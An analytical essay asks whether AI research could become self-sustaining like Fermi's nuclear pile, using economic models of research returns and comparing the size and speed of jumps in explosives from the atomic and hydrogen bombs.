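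In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the pile against the argument that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. He agreed that an almost critical pile came first, but said it preceded the critical one by only an hour. Earlier nuclear experiments had also produced very little useful power. He added that in simple models of self-improvement, as in a pile, behaviour differs hugely between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001.

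The hour that Fermi's pile spent nearly critical is weak evidence about AI, because it doesn't show how quickly anything comparable to k is rising in AI research. The nearly critical period lasts as long as k takes to rise, and it was short for the pile because Fermi's team had already finished building it and was pulling out the last rod. A nearly critical AI would also be much more useful than a nearly critical pile. Companies already sell AI systems that write software, and those systems would be worth having even if they never designed a successor.

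Yudkowsky and Soares return to the pile in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, describes an experiment with no containment building and few of the other safety measures that people would now expect. It took place in the middle of a large city because the building intended for it wasn't ready. Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge at Chicago, didn't ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile was still safe enough because Fermi understood it. He had calculated that it would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, and he knew about the delayed neutrons. They argue that no number of inspectors could have replaced that understanding, and they think nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

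This last claim is a good reason for caution, and it doesn't depend on AI research being like fission. The narrow margin between a useful reactor and a disaster is harder to apply to AI. It exists because a particular fraction of the neutrons from uranium is delayed, and nobody has found a reason for AI to have a similar margin. Reactors can also pass prompt criticality safely. Operators of TRIGA research reactors do this on purpose, relying on fuel that becomes less reactive as it heats up, which ends the surge within a fraction of a second. So even in nuclear engineering, crossing the threshold doesn't determine how far the reaction goes, because k can fall once it is under way.

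### Feedback loops are common

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts doubts that a feedback loop in AI research is worth much as evidence, because positive feedback loops are common and very rarely go fast enough and far enough to dominate anything. The group would change its mind given a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusually fast and persistent, or quantitative models of it that pointed to very fast growth.

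That record is a sensible starting point, but it can mislead when people are trying to strengthen the loop. Uranium ore contains the same feedback loop wherever it occurs, and geologists know of only one place, Oklo in Gabon, where it became self-sustaining in nature. A forecaster in 1941 who relied on that kind of record would have given Fermi very poor odds of achieving a chain reaction. Fermi succeeded because he was deliberately trying to raise k, and AI companies are likewise trying to automate their own research. We therefore need a measure comparable to k for the strength of this particular loop.

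One reader of the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano objected to using k in the analogy. A pile has two variables, k and the number of neutrons. The fuel and its arrangement determine k, and adding neutrons doesn't change it. In the simplest models of self-improvement there is only one variable, because the intelligence that grows also does the improving. The reader thought fire was a better comparison, since a fire both produces heat and needs it to keep burning. The objection is correct, and it matters because if AI both does the research and changes as a result, the strength of the feedback loop may rise or fall as it runs.

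### A multiplication factor for AI research

The nearest counterpart of k comes from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A means getting the same ability from half the computing power. Let C be all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times A doubles when C doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that software which is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. In suitable units,

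$$A = C^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = A$$

The first equation means that A doubles when C has grown by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. By the second equation, AI is also doing research twice as fast as it was one doubling earlier. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time for each doubling compared with the last:

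$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r - 1}$$

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes 1.19 times as long, so progress slows. The table shows these two cases and two others over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The first doubling is assumed to take a year.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time taken, compared with the last doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
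|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 4.8 years | 24.6 years |
| 1.0 | 2.00 times | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 16 days | 3.3 years |

When r is above 1, the doublings get short enough that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. With r at 1.2, they would all finish about nine years after the start. As with Chalmers's speed explosion, something would have to stop this in practice, but the equations don't show what it would be.

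Crossing r = 1 makes much less difference than crossing k = 1. A chain reaction dies out when k is below 1, but when r is below 1, AI still improves without limit, though each doubling takes longer than the last. Values just above and just below r = 1 also give very similar results for a long time. After a thousandfold improvement, a doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than at the start if r is 0.99, and about 7 per cent less time if r is 1.01. In a pile, a k of 1.01 would multiply the neutrons about 21,000-fold over a thousand generations, while a k of 0.99 would leave about one in 23,000. Yudkowsky's remark about 0.999 and 1.001 is therefore right for uranium but wrong for this model, which is about as simple as a model of self-improvement can be. The model can produce extremely fast growth only if r is well above 1.

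### Harder ideas and faster researchers

Thorstad gives several examples of research becoming less productive, besides the eighteen-fold fall for computer chips. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, yet the growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Replacing the angler doesn't make the remaining fish easier to catch, so he expects AI researchers to face the same problem as human ones.

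He is probably right that ideas will get harder to find, but progress doesn't have to slow down as a result. In the model above, research gets harder at every value of r. Even when r is 1.2 and progress is speeding up, each doubling of the researchers' speed takes 1.78 times as much research as the last. Since the researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, progress slows only if the research needed for the next one more than doubles.

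Thorstad's own figures for chips show that r can be far above 1 even when research productivity falls sharply. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times. The eighteen-fold fall in productivity meant that the industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the pace, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by that number gives an r of about 5. By this measure, chip research had excellent returns despite being a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Progress didn't explode, because chips weren't doing the research. This doesn't show that AI software has equally good returns.

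### Estimates of the returns to research

The best-known case for an r above 1 comes from Forethought, a research group in Oxford. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from past improvements in AI algorithms that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. Davidson and Thomas Houlden's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, models how fast such an explosion would go and how close software might come to its limits. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, so they amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

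Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate r differently in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If progress has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, they use a 2024 finding by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, which means efficiency tripled. Staff at the leading companies had been growing two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort tripled too. This puts r at about 1, almost exactly on the threshold.

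That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of yearly progress in algorithms, which range from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of making a model. If research effort tripled each year, those estimates would put r between about 0.4 and 2.1. At the low end, AI research would slow down markedly without outside help, while at the high end it would roughly match the last row of the table above.

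Better software might make the next improvement easier to find, whoever does the research, because it gives them more to build on. Researchers generally agree that this effect is too weak to make progress accelerate by itself, a finding for which Cunningham and colleagues cite both Eth and Davidson and a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho. If progress does accelerate, it will be because AI is doing research.

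### The compute bottleneck

Researchers also need computers, and much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over whether a shortage of them would stop it. Eth and Davidson discuss two versions of this objection, that training an AI system from scratch takes months and that testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. With too few computers, even a thousand brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

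Eth and Davidson reply, in a summary of their paper, that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If each round of improvement means the next experiments need less compute, a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. This is a good reply as long as small experiments are informative about large models, which is in some doubt. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 a year for small ones, so researchers who run only small experiments may miss part of the progress.

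Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of the problem with a formula in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If a company has 100 units of compute, improving its algorithms from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but further improvement adds nothing until the company buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less gloomy explanation of Gundlach's finding. Companies may have developed algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have much more compute each year. If the chip supply stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement. Nobody has tested this, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to measure how far researchers can replace compute as inconclusive.

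A bottleneck can also arise inside the research itself. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the last tenth can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect something like this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model training where results are easy to check and then has to wait for progress on the rest. Some parts can also improve only so far. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its speed can at most double.

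Slow processes can also drive progress. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better still. This second loop depends on factories and power stations, so it runs much more slowly than the software loop. It could act like the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. If the software loop can't sustain acceleration alone but the two loops together can, progress would accelerate at a pace set by chip factories, just as the pile grew at a pace set by its delayed neutrons. In Yudkowsky's "prompt critical" AI, the software loop is strong enough alone. People who expect a software explosion and people who expect a slower one across the whole economy may therefore agree that there is a threshold and differ mainly about which loop will cross it.

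### How strong is the loop in 2026?

In the model so far, AI does all the research, but at present it only helps people do it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is when AI plays this smaller part. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. Doubling the efficiency of software raises an AI model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains an acceleration if those points help researchers enough to double efficiency again without more people or chips. If r is 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

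Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. In early 2025, when Anthropic released its first coding agent, it was unclear whether AI made programmers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. The best models gained about 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

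These figures give a rough counterpart of k. At 9 per cent a point, doubling software efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which in turn produces about 0.56 of another doubling. The table shows how this number changes with r and with the assumed benefit from AI. The second row uses the top of the range of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers gave in a 2026 METR survey. The third row assumes that AI speeds up only the work of people, and that people account for a third of research effort. Salaries make up roughly that share of the cost of developing a model, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

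| How much AI helps | r = 0.83 | r = 1 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research goes four times as fast | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| All research goes twice as fast | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| People work four times as fast, but other inputs don't improve | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Only one of the nine combinations is above 1, and it requires both the highest estimate of progress in algorithms and a fourfold benefit, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Their conclusion therefore looks fairly robust for the average over the past year or so. It is less secure for the present, because averaging over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold when r is 1.

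A loop below the threshold can still make a considerable difference. Suppose a company hires enough people and buys enough chips to double the efficiency of its software. With a loop strength of 0.56, the better AI brings another 0.56 of a doubling, then 0.31, and so on, up to a total of about 2.3 doublings. The same sum, 1/(1 − k), gave the steady neutron level in Fermi's pile before it became critical. A loop strength of 0.19 would bring the total to only about 1.2. In either case, progress would depend on the company continuing to add people and chips. AI research would speed up while the loop got stronger, and observers could easily mistake that for the start of an explosion.

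Other evidence suggests that the loop is strengthening. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at deciding what an AI research project should do next. Claude models released in 2025 chose better than the researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. That growth indicates how much the company values AI models as researchers, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute. Both companies have a commercial interest in appearing close to automating their research.

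Even if the loop did cross the threshold, people in the rest of the economy might not notice at first. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in "narrow" abilities, such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. AI might become far better at improving its own code while remaining mediocre at work that is harder to judge. The pile is therefore a poor guide to how an acceleration would look from outside. A neutron counter measures the neutrons that drive the reaction, but most people would judge AI by its effect on their own work, which might not change until much later.

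Forecasters disagree about whether AI research will reach a critical mass soon. In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are closer than they look, because an AI could build its successor without speeding up progress if each new model took as much work as the last one saved.

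Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. Fermi could read the neutron level each time the rod moved, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how fast their algorithms are improving or how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish these figures. They also suggest that a company could measure the loop directly by giving some of its research teams a more capable model than the other teams have and comparing how much each team achieves.

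## Were nuclear weapons a sudden jump?

Fermi's nuclear reactor produced about half a watt on its first day. Within three years, a bomb that relied on the same kind of chain reaction had destroyed Hiroshima. People who expect AI to change the world abruptly often cite the atomic bomb. Its energy per kilogram was thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosives, but it may not have been an advance in cost.

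### From moonshine to Trinity

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk to the British Association about splitting atoms. His colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had recently split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. *The Times* reported that he called this a very poor way to produce energy and said that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine".

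Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London, read the report the next day. He was also thinking about *The World Set Free*, an H. G. Wells novel that describes atomic bombs. *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (2024) quotes his recollection that he was crossing a street when he realised that a large enough mass of an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. His 1934 patent describes how a critical mass of such a substance would explode, and he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

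Szilard did not know which element would work, or whether any would. He wanted to test all 92, at a cost of about $8,000, but could not raise the money. On 21 December 1938, after years of disappointing experiments, he wrote to the Admiralty suggesting that it withdraw the patent.

That same week in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann wrote up a strange result: bombarding uranium with neutrons had produced barium, whose atoms are only a little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei had split. In March 1939 Szilard confirmed in New York that splitting uranium released further neutrons. He later wrote that he had little doubt that night that the world was "headed for grief". He then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed. The letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that Germany might try to build extremely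 powerful bombs (*The atomic bomb*, 2026).

The American government responded with a small grant. In Britain in 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a small mass of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily, could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. In 1941 a British committee called for an all-out effort, and the United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942. Fermi's pile worked that December, and much larger reactors then made plutonium, which could also fuel a bomb. On 16 July 1945 the project's scientists tested a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert. The test, called Trinity, released about as much energy as 21,000 tons of TNT.

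The first nuclear bomb test, in July 1945, came almost twelve years after Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and two years and seven months after the first working reactor. How quickly the bomb arrived depends on which of these starting points is used.

### Rutherford as a warning

In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell used Szilard's story to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that worrying kinds of AI might be centuries away. Russell replied that only hours may pass between an authority calling something impossible and somebody seeing how to do it. He added that this doesn't prove AI is dangerous. It is also weak evidence about when such AI might arrive, because after those hours Szilard had only an idea, which needed an element he hadn't yet identified.

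Rutherford was also less wrong than the story implies. In Cockcroft and Walton's first experiments, roughly one proton in a billion split a lithium nucleus, so the apparatus used over ten million times as much energy as it released. Europhysics News (2011) calls his remark certainly true of single reactions, since only a chain reaction would make it false. If *The Times* quoted him correctly, his mistake was to extend a conclusion about this method to atoms in general. Newspapers made the claim stronger as they repeated it. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a wire report in New Zealand's *Evening Star*, reported him as saying that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine.

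The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon, according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog. *Atomic Anatomy*, in Science News, also mentions his fear that the energy might come into use before people had learned to live in peace. That fear doesn't prove he misled the public, and one reader of the blog thought most scientists too ambitious to suppress a discovery for such a reason. But if Jenkin is right, Rutherford foresaw the danger and hid it, so his case carries a different warning from the one Russell had in mind.

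Yudkowsky's essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* rests more on Fermi. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) In 1939, three years before he ran the pile, Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, though he admits he has lost the citation. He argues that "fifty years" usually means "I don't see how to do it", and that this feeling stays the same until shortly before somebody succeeds. Experts judge a problem by how hard it is with their present tools, as Rutherford did with his proton beam. People outside the leading project know even less, because progress depends on what the best-informed researchers know.

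The title refers to an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in 1968. When smoke entered a room, 75 per cent of students who were alone reacted, but only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did. A fire alarm solves this problem by making it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky thinks no event before AGI will have the same effect, because people will always be able to dispute what each advance means.

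Yudkowsky's examples are all inventions that did arrive, which makes the experts look worse at forecasting than they were on average. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion power within two decades, and power companies still don't have it. Yudkowsky partly accepts this point, saying that people also predicted "fifty years" when the invention really was fifty years away. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent was a respectable forecast. When he gave it, his colleague Isidor Rabi pointed out that 10 per cent is not a remote possibility if people may die of it, and Fermi was soon measuring neutrons from uranium himself.

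Physicists' foresight improved very quickly after the discovery of fission in December 1938. Before then, Leo Szilard, the one man who had predicted a chain reaction, was ready to give up his patent on it. Within eight months of the discovery, a letter to the president had been written, and within sixteen, Frisch and Peierls had a fair estimate of the bomb's power. The date was still hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to their book (*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*) that even Szilard could not have named the year, and that not knowing when AI will come isn't the same as knowing that it is far off. That seems right. The most useful thing for an AI forecaster to know, then, is whether researchers are still missing a discovery as basic as fission. If they aren't, specialists may get several years of warning, as nuclear physicists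 did, even if the public does not.

### Seven thousand years of progress

In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts measured the jump using the relative effectiveness factor, which is the mass of TNT that gives the same explosion as one unit of mass of another explosive. Gunpowder, which AI Impacts dates to the year 800 for its calculation, has a factor of about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the best explosive before the atomic bomb, dates from 1942 and has a factor of about 1.8. Fat Man, the Nagasaki bomb, weighed about 4.7 tonnes and had the force of 21,000 tonnes of TNT, so its factor was about 4,500.

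AI Impacts assumes that progress was exponential, meaning that each doubling took about the same time. The factor rose 3.6-fold between 800 and 1942, which is fewer than two doublings:

$$\frac{1942-800}{\log_2(1.8/0.5)} \approx \frac{1142}{1.85} \approx 618 \text{ years per doubling}$$

Going from 1.8 to 4,500 took more than eleven further doublings, so the jump was worth

$$\log_2(4500/1.8) \times 618 \approx 11.3 \times 618 \approx 7{,}000 \text{ years}$$

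An earlier post by Katja Grace (2015), who leads research at AI Impacts, estimated that the jump was equal to about 6,000 years of progress at the previous rate. In her illustration, a weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

The size of the jump depends on the assumptions, but it is very large under all of them. Leaving out the early date for gunpowder still gives a jump of over three thousand years. Using a straight-line trend, which adds a fixed amount each year, gives about four million years. AI Impacts also counts the full weight of Fat Man, including its casing, but only the weight of the explosive for TNT and gunpowder. Fat Man contained only about six kilograms of plutonium, so counting only the plutonium would make the jump even larger.

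The 7,000-year figure measures only the size of the jump. Chemists would not actually have matched Fat Man by around the year 9000, because chemical bonds hold too little energy. The best chemical explosives today are still only a little over twice as powerful as TNT.

### The cost of an explosion

AI Impacts also compared what explosions cost. All the figures are in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost for the energy of one ton of TNT |
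|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, average with development costs | $111,000 |
| American plan for 3,000 weapons, 2013 | $400 |

One more bomb cost about $335 million and released energy equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, or $16,800 a ton. Dividing the total cost of $20 billion by the 180,000 tons that nine bombs could release gives an average of about $111,000 a ton. On these numbers, the first atomic bombs cost more per ton of explosive energy than TNT, and only later weapons made nuclear explosive energy cheap.

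The data are very weak. The cost of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission guessed that Fat Man had cost about $25 million. The number of bombs comes from a question-and-answer website that cites a specialist history. The TNT price covers only the explosive, while the atomic figures cover complete weapons, so the comparison probably understates the cost of conventional bombs. AI Impacts concludes that it has too few earlier prices to measure any discontinuity in cost, and that it is unclear whether the first atomic bombs were an improvement.

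This matters to the argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. AI Impacts notes that some theories of continuous progress predict smooth changes in value for money much more strongly than smooth changes in explosive energy per kilogram. Christiano's theory is one of them, because he expects investors to pay for any version that is slightly more useful than the last. If the bomb was no better value for money than conventional explosives, it is a poor counterexample to his view, however large the jump in energy per kilogram.

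For an air force, though, energy per kilogram mattered far more than cost, because bombers had to carry their bombs past the enemy's defences. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated in 1946 that 220 bombers with about 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the damage that one aircraft did at Hiroshima. Suppose a country's defences shoot down a tenth of the bombers in each raid. An attacker with ordinary bombs has lost about two-thirds of its fleet after ten raids and may have to stop. With atomic bombs, each of the nine in ten bombers that get through a single raid can destroy a city.

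So energy per kilogram determined what nuclear weapons could eventually do to a country, but cost and scarcity limited how soon they could do it. By the end of the summer 1946 tests, the United States had built nine atomic bombs and exploded five, leaving four. Historians still disagree about how much Japan's surrender was due to the bombs rather than to the Soviet Union's entry into the war. Something similar could happen with AI if a new system could do things no earlier system could, but cost so much to run that few people could use it.

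### One pile and one invention

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), Grace warns that people confuse two kinds of abruptness. Yudkowsky's analogy is about how quickly the reaction in a single pile grows once the pile passes its critical point. The 7,000-year jump happened in the history of explosives, and Grace argues that it had little to do with critical mass.

She attributes this to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. When a molecule of TNT explodes, it releases about 10 electronvolts, a unit physicists use for the energy of single particles. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 200 million when it splits. The molecule and the atom weigh almost the same, so fission can release nearly twenty million times as much energy per kilogram. Engineers had no intermediate source of explosive energy to use before fission.

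Grace considers the objection that the need for a critical mass did cause the jump, by ruling out small, feeble atomic bombs. She answers that nobody knew about fission until 1938. Even if nuclear weapons had improved steadily from then until 1945, they would still have made about a thousand years of progress each year. Critical mass can therefore explain only a tiny part of the jump.

This is convincing, and it separates two claims about AI that are often made together. If the returns to AI research were high enough, an intelligence explosion could happen without any gap like the one between chemistry and fission. A jump could also happen without self-improvement, if researchers found a much better source of ability. Grace sees no obvious source of this kind in AI. The best candidate is probably a far more efficient learning algorithm, because the chips to run it would already be in place.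 Yudkowsky, who believes an idea is missing, in effect expects something like this. But AI researchers have no measurement of how much a better algorithm would help, whereas physicists had measured the energy of the nucleus decades before anyone could release it.

### Why the first bomb was useful at once

First versions of inventions are usually poor. The Wright brothers' first flight lasted twelve seconds, and early cannons were of little use against walls. But the first atomic bombs used in war destroyed cities. Even the scientists at Trinity, the first nuclear test, hadn't been sure the bomb would be that powerful. In their betting pool on its yield, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, chose 300 tons of TNT, and the physicist Isidor Rabi won with 18,000.

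The jump was sudden partly because material was scarce. About 90 per cent of the Manhattan Project's spending went on factories and on producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Any bomb needs a critical mass for a chain reaction, so a weak bomb needs nearly as much of this material as a strong one, and there was little reason to build a weak one first. The factories also took so long that the designers had about two years to improve the rest of the bomb through calculations and experiments with ordinary explosives. By the time there was enough plutonium for a test, the design was mature.

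Secrecy hid the earlier stages. Crude versions of the technology existed, such as Fermi's pile, but the government didn't sell them and newspapers couldn't describe them. A physicist inside the project saw six years of steady work, while almost everyone else learned about nuclear weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

The war also sped up the spending. The Manhattan Project cost $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, nearly all of it spent within four years. Edward Teller recalled Niels Bohr saying in 1939 that nobody could separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb without turning the whole country into a factory. By Teller's account, when Bohr later saw the project, he remarked that the Americans had done just that. In peacetime, governments and companies might have spent the same money over decades, perhaps starting with reactors for electricity, and the bomb would have surprised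 fewer people.

Modern AI has been different in the first two respects. Weak language models were worth selling, so companies released them and the public could watch them improve. This favours Christiano's expectation that mediocre versions will come first. AI development would become more like the Manhattan Project if a company kept its best models for its own research and outsiders saw only what it chose to release. Progress might then look like a jump to outsiders, though the company's staff would have seen it happen gradually.

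### From the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks people pay too much attention to the first atomic bomb. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares human-level AI (AGI) to the atomic bomb and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, to the hydrogen bomb. The Hiroshima bomb did roughly as much damage as hundreds of bombers had already done to Tokyo. Seven years later, a hydrogen bomb was about a thousand times as powerful, with more explosive force than all the bombs of the Second World War combined. He expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to matter just as much, and to take perhaps less than a year.

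The numbers are about right for explosive yield, but the step was less of a leap than they suggest.

| Date | Device | Yield, tons of TNT | Weight, tonnes | Relative effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Fat Man, fission | 21,000 | 4.7 | 4,500 |
| 1 November 1952 | Mike, hydrogen | 10.4 million | 74 | 140,000 |
| 15 November 1952 | King, fission | 500,000 | 3.9 | 130,000 |
| March 1954 | Bravo, hydrogen | 15 million | 10.7 | 1.4 million |

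Mike, the first full-scale hydrogen device, was a refrigerated installation the size of a building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Two weeks later the United States tested a fission bomb, King, that released almost as much energy per kilogram. Fission weapons had been improving quickly, and hydrogen weapons only moved clearly ahead with Bravo. Grace estimates that by 1960 the best weapons released five million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. That is about ten doublings in the fifteen years after Fat Man, or one every eighteen months. By that measure, the hydrogen bomb was part of a period of fast but continuous progress. A thousandfold increase in yield also destroys only about a hundred times the area, because much of the energy of a very large explosion goes into places that a smaller one would already have flattened.

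A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to compress and ignite its fuel, so the first invention was a working part of the second, as AGI would be in Aschenbrenner's scenario. But physicists still had to work out the hydrogen bomb's design themselves. Fermi suggested the idea of a fusion bomb to Teller in 1941, and physicists had no workable design until Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in early 1951. The test followed in under two years. Most of the delay was due to the lack of a workable design, and having atomic bombs did not help physicists find one any faster.

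Aschenbrenner's case therefore depends on his argument about automated research, which the history of the bombs can't support. He estimates that by about 2027 companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, or about 100,000 times over a decade, and he thinks these AI researchers could make a decade's progress in a year or less. He accepts that limited computing power would slow them down, so he assumes that about a million times the research effort would speed up progress only tenfold. He also allows a year or two for automating the last and hardest parts of the research, which would put the tenfold speed-up in 2028 and superintelligence at the end of the decade.

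Nobody has observed research effort growing by anything close to a millionfold while the supply of computers stayed fixed, so Aschenbrenner's estimate of a tenfold gain is untested, though it sounds cautious. Perhaps the best objection, which he credits to his friend James Bradbury, is that tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning yet contribute fairly little to progress at the leading companies. If that is because academics lack computers, adding millions of AI researchers to the same stock of chips might also achieve less than he expects. The objection is much weaker if academics instead lack the companies' private knowledge, which the AI researchers would have.

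The later history of the hydrogen bomb also differs from what he predicts for AI. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with a yield of 50 million tons of TNT in 1961, and nobody has exploded a larger one since. Larger bombs were possible, but armed forces had little use for them and turned to smaller, more accurate weapons. The American B61-12, for instance, has a yield of at most 50,000 tons and replaces a bomb with a yield of up to 360,000. Companies and governments would probably keep finding uses for more intelligence, so a lack of demand is unlikely to stop AI in the same way.

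## How often has technology jumped, and has AI?

The atomic bomb is a single case, and people who argue from it usually picked it because it was abrupt. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examines how typical such jumps are. Its 2020 version covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to syphilis deaths. Ten events each clearly put one of these measures more than a hundred years ahead of its past trend.

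### How the survey measured a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers began with about ninety suggestions. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website and searched Google Images for graphs that looked abrupt. Then they looked for measures with good historical records. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, they used the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

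For each new data point, they estimated how fast the measure had been rising before it. They assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data very clearly had another shape, and took the average rate over whichever earlier period seemed relevant. The size of a discontinuity is then

$$\frac{\text{progress since the last data point}}{\text{earlier rate of progress}} \;-\; \text{years since the last data point}$$

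Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800. The extra 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the elapsed time means that a measure that stands still for a century and then suddenly catches up with its old trend has no discontinuity, even though the sudden rise might surprise everyone at the time.

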